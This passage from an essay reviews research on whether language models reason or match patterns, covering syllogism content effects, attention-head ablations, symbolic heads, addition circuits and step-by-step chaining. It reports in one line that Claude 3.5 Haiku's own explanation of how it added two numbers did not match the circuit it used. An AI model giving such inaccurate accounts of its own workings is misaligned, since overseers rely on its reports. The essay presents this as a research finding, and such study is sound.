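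All this fits the pattern-matching view, except that the models must have contained information about logical form as well as content. When Bertolazzi and colleagues used a correcting vector to separate the two directions, content effects shrank and accuracy rose. This would not have helped a model that matched only content, so plausibility must have been interfering with the information about logical form.

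People can also know a rule and fail to apply it. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe adults who define even numbers correctly but sometimes mistake 798 for an odd number, presumably because two of its digits are odd. They argue that people overcome such limits with outside aids, such as written numerals, diagrams and language itself. A chain of thought could be a similar aid, which would explain why it nearly removed the content effect in Qwen3-14B.

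### Chicago and the painting

Syllogisms are a school exercise, and people might be unusually bad at them. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested everyday cause and effect instead. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with a blank and two options, drawn from a set of 433. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. Turning around doesn't change where anything is, so the answer is north. A second scenario replaces Chicago with a painting. Anyone applying this rule should find the two equally easy.

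On one type of compass question, people were right 64% of the time about distant landmarks and 58% about nearby objects, where guessing would give 50%. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a distant landmark such as Chicago brings to mind a map, on which north is fixed, while a nearby object such as a painting brings to mind a room, where people rarely think in compass directions. If this were right, people should do better with nearby objects when the question is about "in front of" and "behind", but they did worse, at 67% against 75% for distant landmarks. (The paper's discussion describes the opposite pattern, which its own averages contradict.) Perhaps nearby objects are harder to keep track of, or the questions in the two groups differed in other ways.

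A follow-up with more closely matched scenarios gave a much larger effect. People read that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, then chose whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. With coffee, 79% correctly chose colder, but fewer than 1% did when the scenario used stew instead. Carelessness is unlikely to explain an error that nearly everyone makes. People probably assumed that someone who turns on a stove near a stew means to heat the stew. This looks like a good example of Margolis's view that a wrong answer is usually a sensible answer to some other question. This explanation also makes the result weaker evidence of poor human reasoning, since people may have reasoned well about a story they had filled in themselves.

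Overall, people scored 71%. The model whose answers best matched theirs, Google's Gemma-4-12B, scored 61%, but the same kinds of question were hard for it. Across categories and question formats, its confidence in the right answer had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. When people in a second group later got another look at the questions they had missed, they tended to repeat their mistakes and defend them.

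### Which parts of the model produce the errors

People and models could make similar errors for different reasons, so Studdiford and Lupyan searched Gemma for the components responsible. These components are attention heads, though the paper sometimes calls them neurons. The researchers wrote six variants of each question. Three changed the structure and therefore the right answer, for example by replacing "north of" with "south of". The other three changed only the content, for example by replacing "painting" with "mountain".

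They then patched activations from the variants into the original question, one head at a time, and measured the change in

$$\mathrm{LD} = \text{score of the right answer} - \text{score of the wrong answer}.$$

A head is content-sensitive if the content variants cause the larger change, and structure-sensitive if the structural variants do. Gemma had both kinds. Finally, the researchers set the outputs of growing numbers of heads to zero. Removing even a few content-sensitive heads made the model's answers less like people's. Removing structure-sensitive heads reduced this resemblance less than removing heads at random. The 15 models that best matched people showed the same pattern on average, although the effects of their individual heads were estimates.

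They conclude that models resemble people because they match patterns. However, the test favours that result. Suppose the structure-sensitive heads add a fixed amount $s$ towards the right answer on every question, while the content-sensitive heads add an amount $c_i$ that varies with question $i$. If $y_i$ is the share of people who get question $i$ right, then

$$\operatorname{corr}(s + c_i,\; y_i) = \operatorname{corr}(c_i,\; y_i).$$

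Removing $s$ leaves the correlation unchanged, even if $s$ is why the model gets most questions right. Real heads don't fit this simplified case exactly, but the point still applies. The experiment is much better evidence about the source of the human-like pattern of errors than about the source of the correct answers. Studdiford and Lupyan also measured accuracy, and removing content-sensitive heads reduced it more than removing structure-sensitive ones, but the statistical evidence for this was far weaker. Supporters of general procedures cite other researchers' reports of attention heads that carry out abstract, symbol-like operations.

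### The most accurate models resembled people less

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% on the same questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 87%, both well above the human average. They matched the human answers less closely than weaker models did, because they avoided mistakes that people often make.

That is a problem for the thesis, because its evidence that models match patterns is largely that they fail where people fail, and this evidence weakens as models improve at the task. Studdiford and Lupyan reply that the best models probably still match patterns but have learned to form abstractions that suit the task. This is a guess, since they say they couldn't inspect these models. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so someone with enough computing power could test the guess on that model at least.

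R1 still resembled people to some extent, since it wrote longer chains of thought on the questions that people found harder, even after controlling for question type. So R1 may have had the same difficulties and overcome them through its written steps. Its first response could still come from pattern matching, with the written steps correcting it. But then the correction is the part that most people would call reasoning, and the study provides no evidence on how it works.

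### How abstract the patterns can be

Defenders of the view also need to show that patterns can be abstract enough for reasoning. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced most of the content words in a passage with invented ones and asked models to translate the result into English. Given a longer passage as context, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", close to the original "He dragged a second chair". Word order, endings such as "-ed" and small words such as "the" were enough to narrow down the meaning.

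Some of their passages may have been in the training data, but a sports report from the day of the test was not. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that the report was about American football from little more than the numbers and the grammar, but it got the argument backwards. The report warned readers not to forget a player's years of "relative mediocrity", which the model translated as years of "steady growth".

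Evidence about where such patterns come from is available for mathematics. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked which training documents had made a model's answers more likely. The direct way to find out is to remove a document, retrain the model and compare, which is far too expensive to do millions of times. They estimated the effect with an influence function,

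$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(x),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the training loss on document $x$, $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer, and $H$ describes how the total training loss curves as the weights change. Roughly, the formula estimates how a little more weight on $x$ in training would have shifted the model, and how much that shift would have helped the answer.

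The researchers scored 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, writing out its steps for the latter. The reasoning questions involved doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving simple equations.

| | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
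|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer there | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The factual answers depended on particular documents that stated the fact, and a document that mattered for one fact rarely mattered for another. For reasoning questions, a document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others, whatever the numbers. Many of these documents gave the slope formula or code for it, such as a JavaScript function that computes $(y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$. On average, each document had less influence than in the factual case. The answers to many of the arithmetic steps appeared in the 5 million documents but had little influence.

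This is good evidence that the models did not retrieve stored answers, at least for these problems. It is much weaker evidence on whether they used templates or general procedures. The slope formula is a template with four slots, and the correlations were mostly absent between different types of reasoning, so the method did not detect a shared reasoning skill. What Ruis and colleagues call procedural knowledge could therefore be what Chollet calls a memorised program. The method also left out the attention weights and the later fine-tuning. It covered only a small sample of the training data, so it might have missed a few rare but decisive documents. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly lacked the correlations.

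### Does the view predict anything?

If a right answer shows a good pattern and a wrong answer shows a bad one, no result could count against the view. Massaro made this complaint about Margolis, who could find a real-life situation to justify any choice of cards in the selection task. Massaro wrote that an account that can explain every choice has "no predictive power". Bricken's version is open to the same complaint, since he also counts Holmes's deductions as association.

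Studdiford and Lupyan fairly reply that pattern matching predicts a particular kind of error. Accuracy should vary by degrees with logically irrelevant details, and the same person or model should get one version of a problem right and another wrong. The stew and coffee examples fit this prediction, as does models' tendency to give the familiar answer to an altered riddle. A system that applied an abstract rule without error would not behave this way. But a system that had the rule and sometimes misapplied it because familiar content interfered would make similar errors. The hidden information about validity in the Qwen and Gemma models suggests that this sometimes happens.

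A narrower definition of pattern matching makes the claim easier to test. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, object that researchers usually leave the term undefined and diagnose pattern matching only after a model has failed. They define it as substituting one fragment of input for another in a new context, where the two fragments have occurred in at least $k$ shared contexts and led to the same result every time. A model's coverage is the set of inputs it can reach from its training examples by such substitutions, and researchers can compute it before testing the model.

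One study trained small transformers on two-step problems built from random tables, so that swapping was the main way to generalise. With 10,000 training examples, a single shared context was logically enough to settle every new combination of known steps, but the networks needed more. Their accuracy rose with the number of shared contexts, and combinations with little support improved late or poorly. A learner that had worked out the rule from the minimum evidence would not behave this way, so the experiment could have contradicted the prediction of graded success. Accuracy stayed at chance outside the coverage, but this was unavoidable because no learner can predict an unseen entry in a random table.

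Under this definition, experiments could refute the claim that all reasoning is pattern matching. A network that succeeded outside its coverage would need another mechanism, and Chang and colleagues propose two. The network could use general properties of an operation, such as $a + b = b + a$, or it could reuse one operation at several steps. Bricken could still call these higher-level associations, but the disagreement would then be about terminology, because a network that reused one operation wherever it was needed would have what the optimists mean by a general procedure.

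## The view that training builds general procedures

Programmers use variables to make one operation work in many cases. The instruction "return the larger of $a$ and $b$", for example, works on any pair of numbers. Optimists about language models think that training can put instructions like this in a network's weights without an engineer writing them. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that human thought needs machinery for variables and that the standard neural networks of the time lacked it. Many optimists agree that this machinery is necessary but think a network can learn it from data.

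High scores can't settle whether training builds general procedures, because a model with enough stored templates would also score well. The case for this view therefore rests mainly on what researchers have found inside networks.

### From matching words to matching roles

An induction head copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It is a small operation on variables, since it works with any token. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found induction heads in much larger models than the first ones studied, and suggested that some of them also match tokens that are similar but not identical.

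Literal matching fails on a puzzle such as "lamp river lamp, coat moss coat, drum fork". The examples have no words in common, only the pattern ABA, so the next word should be "drum". But "fork" has not occurred before, so an induction head has nothing to match. Marcus and his colleagues used sequences of this type in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama3-70B, one of Meta's open models, solves these puzzles. Each prompt had two complete examples and an unfinished third, all made from random English tokens and all following the same pattern, either ABA or ABB. The model completed 95% of the prompts correctly. The researchers describe three kinds of attention head that work in sequence.

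Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, act at the last word of each complete example. At the second "lamp", such a head attends to the earlier "lamp", which is in first place. It copies mainly the place, not the word. It thus adds a code for the variable A to the residual stream, which amounts to "same as the first item", whatever that item is. In an ABB example, the match is in second place, so the head adds the code for B.

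Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work like induction heads but on variables instead of words. They act at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. They attend to the last position of each complete example, where the variable is A in both cases, and predict A.

In the later layers, retrieval heads turn the variable back into a word. They locate the item in role A of the unfinished example, "drum", and copy it. Programmers call this dereferencing, which means using a variable's name to fetch its current value.

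### Patching a rule without patching the answer

Attention patterns that fit an explanation are weak evidence for it, so the researchers used activation patching. One prompt follows ABA and ends with "drum fork", so the answer is "drum". The other follows ABB and ends with "fork drum", so the answer is also "drum". The complete examples also end in the same words in both prompts. Neither prompt gives "fork" by itself, so if patching activations from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt makes the model answer "fork", the patch must have carried something about the rule, which the model then applied to "drum fork", rather than a ready-made answer.

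Yang and colleagues measured the effect with

$$s = \left[f^*(\text{fork}) - f^*(\text{drum})\right] - \left[f(\text{fork}) - f(\text{drum})\right],$$

where $f$ is the model's score for a word before the patch and $f^*$ is the score after it. A large $s$ means that the patch moved the model towards the answer that the other rule would give. Patches had this effect in the early layers at the last word of each complete example, and in the middle layers at the end of the prompt, as the account predicts. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the two words of the unfinished example. This time the effect appeared in later layers.

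They also removed heads, starting with those that had the highest scores. For each of the three kinds, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they removed low-scoring heads from the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of them to have a similar effect. The patching and removal experiments each used only 20 prompts, though the pattern was clear. The conference version of the study extended the tests to 13 models from four families. It found similar mechanisms in Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, but not in the older GPT-2 models, which were poor at the task and rarely had symbol abstraction heads.

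The variables are not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads mainly reflected the variable, but they also retained some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the content effects in models' reasoning, which would fit the earlier evidence that familiar content interferes with information about logical form.

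They also consider their results incompatible with the description of language models as approximate retrieval engines. For this task they seem right, because a model that only rebuilt likely completions from its training data would have little use for a code that means "same as the first item". But "reasoning" is a strong word for a computation that only decides which of two places to copy from, and Chollet could reply that the examples in the prompt select one of two stored templates. The model does have to make that selection using relations between words it has never seen together, which is more than filling a slot in a template. Nobody has shown that it can apply these heads to their own output, as a procedure for ordering thirty people would require.

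### What training has to contain

Llama's training data are too large and varied to show where the heads came from. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of puzzle, with one complete example per prompt. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads in the first layer but did not develop the other two kinds. At the end of the prompt, the network kept the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of the vector space. Over the following layers, it rotated these parts for one rule and left them unchanged for the other, so that the right word ended up where the output step would read it. A circuit found in one model may therefore be missing from another that applies the same rule and behaves identically.

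To measure how far a network relied on an abstract code for the rule, the researchers averaged its activations at the third word over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts. Call the averages $\hat e_A$ and $\hat e_B$. On a new ABA prompt they replaced the activation $z$ at that word, in every layer, with

$$z - \hat e_A + \hat e_B.$$

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gave the answer for the opposite rule. If the network stores the rule separately from the words, one pair of averages should work for all prompts. The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data was.

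| What the researchers varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Share of tokens that always play the same role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 100 tokens: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

Networks trained on only 200 examples failed on new prompts. Those trained with a small vocabulary answered new prompts correctly but still had a flip rate of 5%. They had found a solution based on statistics about individual tokens. When training continued long past that point, the flip rate rose sharply.

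The networks' behaviour could also reveal the shortcut. In some training sets, every token always had the same role, A or B, so a network could learn the roles token by token. When Li and Webb reversed the roles in the test, networks trained with 100 tokens failed, while those trained with a larger vocabulary still succeeded. A network can feasibly memorise the roles of a few tokens, but when there are many, a rule that ignores their identity is probably easier to learn.

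The choice of architecture mattered much less. The researchers removed several transformer features that might help with variables, such as the separate matrices for queries, keys and values, but the flip rate stayed at about 90% or above. Networks built only from multilayer perceptrons showed the same signs. This agrees with Geerts and colleagues' finding that adding distant pairs to the training data fixed a failure of transitive inference. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025), a related study of small models, reports that two layers are enough to learn and use an abstract sequence template.

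These results support the optimists' claim that models can learn operations on variables from suitable data, without any built-in machinery. They do not show that ordinary text is suitable data for every kind of inference. The experiments also used very few rules, and a high flip rate only shows that the model encodes the rule separately and that its answer depends on that encoding.

### Tasks and moves as directions

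A model could use such codes for much more than ABA. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Eric Todd and colleagues gave models prompts with several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites. A small number of attention heads carried a compact code for the task, in the form of a vector. When the researchers extracted this vector and added it to the activations on a prompt without examples, the model often performed the task anyway. The vector works rather like a function's name in a program, in that later layers use it to select an operation stored elsewhere in the weights.

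Yang and colleagues found that, across the attention heads of Llama3-70B, scores for symbolic induction correlated at 0.82 with scores for producing function vectors, but at only 0.13 with scores for ordinary induction. Largely the same heads therefore perform symbolic induction and produce function vectors. A model may form a function vector by detecting a pattern among the roles in its examples.

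Models may also have directions in their activations for broader modes of working. Yihuai Hong and colleagues, in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025), found linear features that separate questions requiring reasoning from questions requiring recall. Pushing a model's activations along these directions changed its performance on reasoning tasks. This suggests that models process the two kinds of question differently, which would be unnecessary if they only stored answers. But the result doesn't show what steps a model takes when it reasons.

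*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models with their base models, the language models they were further trained from. It examines whether the extra training adds new reasoning steps, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal, or mostly teaches the model when to use steps it already has.

They first sorted sentences from the reasoning models' written work into between 5 and 15 kinds per model, using a small network that groups sentences by their activations. For each kind they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activations about a third of the way up the stack, pushes it towards that kind of step. Finally they ran both models on the same text. If the two agreed on the next token, the hybrid system used it. If they disagreed, the reasoning model's activations determined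 which vector to add, and the base model, with this vector added, produced the token. The measure of success was

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}{\text{reasoning model's accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}.$$

The base model Qwen2.5-32B solved 69.5% of the GSM8K school problems without the vectors and 95.5% with them, close to the 97.2% solved by the reasoning model trained from it by reinforcement learning. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the vectors raised its score from 61.1% to 81.8%, while the reasoning model scored 95.8%. Across four models trained purely by reinforcement learning and three benchmarks, the vectors closed an average of about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models, and were applied to only 5% to 12% of tokens. The researchers argue that so few vectors, used so rarely, could not have supplied the answers.

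The controls also support the result. Recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% on the two models tested when the kinds of step were chosen at random. The base model did worse than it had without help when random directions replaced the trained vectors.

Recovery was only about 11% for four models trained by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate reasoning written by a stronger one. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. The conclusion about distillation is less certain because, as they acknowledge, their method may have missed the right vectors.

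The title's claim that base models already know how to reason is a little strong, even for the other group. The reasoning model was still part of the hybrid and made its most important decisions. It had also supplied the tokens used to train the vectors. Some of the gain may have come from making the base model's answers more orderly, which helps on a test but isn't a reasoning skill. Still, five to fifteen vectors could not have taught a model algebra, so the base model must already have had most of the ability to carry out individual steps. This supports the view that pretraining stores operations, and it fits Chollet's amended account, in which ordinary models have the functions and reasoning models learn to recombine them.

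### The shape of a written argument

If a model has operations that ignore content, two arguments with the same logical form should affect its activations in similar ways even when their topics differ. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (*The Geometry of Reasoning*, 2026) tested this by writing arguments with the same logical form about different topics and in different languages. They fed each argument to a model one step at a time and recorded a vector $y_t$ after each step $t$. These vectors form a path through the model's activation space.

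The position of a path depended mostly on its topic. The researchers then looked at the change from one step to the next,

$$\Delta y_t = y_t - y_{t-1},$$

which they treat as the path's velocity, and at its curvature. They measured curvature by taking three points on the path, drawing the circle through them and dividing 1 by its radius. By these measures, paths with the same logical form were alike across topics and languages, and paths with different forms were less alike even on the same topic. When the researchers shuffled the order of the steps, the similarity in velocity and curvature collapsed, but the similarity in position remained.

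There is a simple reason why the change between steps might bring out logical form. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a topic part $c$, which stays the same throughout the argument, and a logical part $l_t$. Then

$$\Delta y_t = (c + l_t) - (c + l_{t-1}) = l_t - l_{t-1},$$

and the topic drops out. Real activations won't split this neatly, but the result does suggest that the models represent logical relations in a partly separate way. Zhou and colleagues see it as a challenge to the idea that language models only repeat statistical patterns in text. I would be too quick to infer a reasoning procedure from it, however.

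The models were given finished arguments, and a person can follow a proof they could not have written. Arguments with the same form also use words such as "if" and "therefore" at the same points, which may account for part of the similarity. Because the researchers compared paths without altering them, the results don't show that the models use this geometry to reach conclusions.

### Addition as a hard case

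General procedures should be easiest to find in addition. Children learn one that works for numbers of any length: add the last digits, carry if necessary, move one column to the left and repeat. Many pages on the internet explain it.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for an algorithm of this kind in several open models, including Llama3-8B, and reported in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that they found a "bag of heuristics" instead. Many individual neurons in the later MLPs respond to simple numerical patterns. One might be active when the first number falls within a certain range, and another when the result has a certain remainder. Each active neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. Roughly, the score of a possible answer $y$ to $a + b$ is

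$$S(y) = \sum_k h_k(a,b)\, v_k(y),$$

where $h_k$ is how active neuron $k$ is and $v_k(y)$ is how much it favours $y$. No neuron computes the sum, but the right answer usually fits more of the patterns than any other number does.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a more orderly arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum at roughly 92. A parallel path computes the last digit exactly. Its features act like a table entry, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Later features combine the estimate and the digit to produce 95. When prompted to explain how it did the sum, the model produced a description of the school method of carrying the one, which didn't match the circuit.

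This method is sound if the estimate is good enough. Let $s$ be the true sum and $e$ the estimate. If

$$|e - s| < 5,$$

then $s$ is the only whole number with the right last digit that lies less than 5 from $e$, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. The method is also economical. A table for every pair of numbers below 100 would need 10,000 entries, while a table for pairs of last digits needs only 100.

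Whether the model's method of addition counts as a procedure depends on which part of the definition matters most. The method works on pairs of numbers that the model need not have seen together, so it is not a memorised list of answers. Parts of it are also used in other settings. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for 6 plus 9 were active when the model was predicting the year in a journal citation, where the year follows from the volume number and the year the journal began. This is good evidence of a reusable operation, since the citation isn't written as an addition problem.

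The school method handles longer numbers by applying the same step to more columns, but the circuit for 36 + 59 doesn't repeat a step in this way. To add two ten-digit numbers as the circuit does, the model would still need an estimate within 5 of the true answer, an error of less than about one part in a billion. The circuit is therefore a general method for small numbers, built from reusable parts, and falls between a template and a procedure. The heuristics of Nikankin and colleagues are further from the school method, though they too can give correct answers to new sums. Both studies examined addition done without written steps, so a model that writes out the columns may well follow the school method.

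### Symbols made from parts that depend on content

The addition circuits are untidy, and so are the attention heads that change their output with irrelevant content. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) argue that untidy parts do not rule out symbols, because symbolic structure can exist in a whole vector even if no single number in it looks like a symbol. McCoy, a linguist at Yale, compares this to a pointillist painting, which is only dots up close but shows patterns from further away (Newsroom America, *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans*, 2026).

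The argument uses an idea that Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, published in 1990. A sentence such as "cats chase dogs" consists of fillers (the words) in roles (subject, verb and object). If a network simply added the vectors for the words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same. Smolensky's solution, the tensor product representation, multiplies each filler by its role before adding:

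$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b,$$

where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the vectors for a filler and its role. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a table of numbers. $W$ and $b$ then stretch, rotate and shift the result into an ordinary vector.

For a small example, leave out the verb, $W$ and $b$. Let cats be $(2,1)$ and dogs $(1,3)$, and let the subject role be $(1,1)$ and the object role $(1,-1)$. Then the two sentences are

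$$\text{cats chase dogs} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{dogs chase cats} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each entry mixes both words and both roles, so none stands for "cats" or "subject" alone, and anyone who tested the entries separately would find that they all depend on content. But one fixed operation, averaging a table's two columns, finds the subject whatever it is. It gives $(2,1)$, which is cats, for the left-hand table and $(1,3)$, which is dogs, for the right-hand table.

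To test whether real networks do something similar, McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the vectors inside a model, then replaced those vectors with the equation's output. If the model still gave the right answers, the equation had captured the information the model needed. Their fullest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and three kinds of grammatical transformation. They replaced the vectors for the variable parts of the input at every layer, and average accuracy never fell by more than 2.36 percentage points. The best-fitting version assumed that each token's vector holds information about that token and all earlier ones, with roles specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list called x".

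The researchers chose these roles themselves, so a good fit could partly reflect structure they had put into the equation. Their interventions are more convincing. In "−2 + 3 × −4", they subtracted the equation's vector for 3 in its role and added the vector for 8 in the same role. The model then tended to answer −34 instead of −14, and edits of this type worked about 98% of the time. They could also keep a filler and change its role. After such an edit to "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model behaved as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was about 90%.

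The networks seem to combine words and roles systematically, rather than having a separate code for every pairing, such as "cats as subject". To check this, the researchers withheld some pairings while fitting the equation and then tested it on them. If the codes were unrelated, the equation could match $n$ withheld words to their $n$ places only by chance, with probability $1/n!$. It generally did much better than this in tests on small networks and on sentence vectors from seven language models.

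The structure was approximate, though. In a separate experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from a language model's vector for the final full stop. The decoder often did better with vectors from the fitted equation than with the model's own vectors, even though it had been trained on the model's. They take this to mean that the model has a noisy version of a symbolic structure and that the equation produces a clean version.

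Their account covers how a network represents a problem but leaves open how it computes those representations. A spreadsheet can keep every number in a labelled cell without containing a formula that adds them. Similarly, GPT-OSS might represent each number in "7 + −6 × 3" according to its role and still rely on a bag of heuristics to work out the answer.

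## The view that reasoning is a chain of small learned steps

A model that can write out intermediate steps needs to store much less in its weights than one that has to answer immediately. It could store only short steps, each taking a problem from one state to the next, and build a long inference by writing down each result and continuing from there. Neither the training data nor any part of the network would have to contain the whole argument.

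### Learning from a world seen in pieces

Writing out intermediate steps can help a model even though it adds no new information about the world. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) attributes this benefit to the fact that a model learns about the world in separate pieces. The paper's example is the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but pages about countries rarely give the climate of the capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" replaces a question that is rare in its training data with one that is common.

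Suppose a model has met A with B and B with C, but never A with C. If B carries all the influence that A has on C, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_{B} P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A),$$

and the model can learn both factors on the right from what it has seen.

To test this, the researchers built artificial worlds of 100 linked variables, each either 0 or 1, and trained a small transformer on a million samples from each world. Each sample showed only a cluster of neighbouring variables, and 25 pairs in each world never appeared together. The network then had to estimate how one variable in such a pair depended on the other.

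The network did this much better if it first generated values for the variables in between, and it did about as well whether it or the researchers chose those variables. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help. Generating intermediate values also helped little or not at all if the training samples had shown nearly all the variables at once, or clusters of variables with little influence on each other. With such clusters, the network had no reliable steps to chain, and its estimates stayed close to the base rate, which is how often the target variable is 1 overall.

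Prystawski and colleagues also prove a simple version of the result. Their ideal learner has seen only neighbouring pairs from a chain of variables, and a penalty in training pulls all its estimates towards equal probabilities. Asked directly about two distant variables with $n$ possible values, it gives every value a probability of $1/n$. If it goes through the variables in between, its estimate on average is

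$$\lambda p + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{n}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1,$$

where $p$ is the true probability. This is always closer to $p$, unless $p$ is $1/n$ to begin with.

The network had stored only associations between particular items, such as "variable 42 makes variable 17 more likely". Its inferences were new, but they were built from these memorised associations. A correct conclusion that never occurred in training is therefore weak evidence that a model has stored a higher-order pattern.

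### Few edges, many paths

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) apply a similar idea to text in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*. They argue that pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning are ends of a spectrum, and that a model's place on it depends on how much of the preceding text it needs to predict the next token.

If a model needs only the last $c$ tokens to choose the next one, its possible steps form a de Bruijn graph. This graph has a node for every possible string of $c$ tokens, and a directed edge from one string to another wherever adding a token and dropping the oldest turns the first into the second. With two symbols, 0 and 1, and $c = 4$, there are 16 nodes, and writing 1 after 0110 leads to 1101. A written solution is a path from a starting node to an answer. Valid solutions use only some of the edges, and the researchers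 exclude loops so that every path ends.

Paths multiply much faster than edges. Eleven junctions in a row with two roads between each and the next have 20 roads but $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ routes. For a vocabulary of $V$ symbols, Nadgir and colleagues construct graphs in which

$$|E| \le \frac{V^c(V+1)}{2}, \qquad P_{\text{tot}} \ge \sum_{t=0}^{V-2m}\binom{V-2m}{t}^{c},$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges, $P_{\text{tot}}$ is the number of paths, and $m$ is a whole number above 1 that limits how many starting and answer nodes there can be. With $V = 24$, $c = 2$ and $m = 2$, the graph has at most 7,200 edges and at least 138 billion paths.

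A learner that has seen every edge can follow all of these paths. To cover all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of them, it needs on average at most

$$P_\epsilon \le \frac{|E|}{\epsilon}$$

random example paths. The argument is short. As long as more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the paths contain an unseen edge, each new example has a chance above $\epsilon$ of revealing one. The average wait for the next new edge is therefore under $1/\epsilon$ examples, and there are only $|E|$ edges to find. In the example above, 144,000 paths would be enough to cover 95%, which is about one path in a million.

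The training examples can also be short. In these graphs, paths of at most $2c+1$ steps cover every edge, while the longest path has at least $c(V-2m+1)$ steps. In the earlier example, these bounds are 5 and 42. So a learner could train on short solutions and then follow long ones, provided it treats each step separately.

Transformers trained on such graphs behaved roughly as the theory predicts. The number of examples they needed grew in proportion to the number of edges, and some learned over 95% of the paths after training on as few as one in a hundred billion of them. The criterion was lenient, since a path counted as learned if the transformer gave it more than a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely.

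### A disguise the network did not see through

The researchers then disguised the graphs by cutting each path into blocks and giving every block its own fixed substitution of symbols, so that a 4 might become a 1 in the second block and a 3 in the third. The underlying graph stayed the same, but the number of examples the transformer needed rose in line with the number of edges visible in the disguised text. If it had discovered the underlying graph, it would have needed no more examples than before. Learning a step in one notation did not seem to help it with the same step in another.

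This seems to conflict with Li and Webb's finding that small networks learned a rule that ignored the identity of the tokens once the data were varied enough. But Li and Webb's puzzles followed a simple rule, whereas the edges of a random graph are arbitrary facts that a network can only memorise.

Real text can't work like this throughout. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 70, the full de Bruijn graph has $10^{355}$ edges. Only a tiny share of them make sense, but even that share is far more than any training data could cover. A model that can subtract 13 from both sides of an equation it has never seen must have learned that step at least as a template. The de Bruijn account explains well how short steps combine into long solutions, but explaining the steps themselves requires one of the other views.

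### One equation, written two ways

Equations make a better test for this reason. Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to solve problems such as $-4(2x+13)+10=-122$. Some versions learned to name each operation and then restate the equation, while others learned to write only the names of the operations before the answer.

| Operation | Equation restated |
|---|---|
| Subtract 10 from both sides | $-4(2x+13) = -132$ |
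| Divide both sides by −4 | $2x+13 = 33$ |
| Subtract 13 from both sides | $2x = 20$ |
| Divide both sides by 2 | $x = 10$ |

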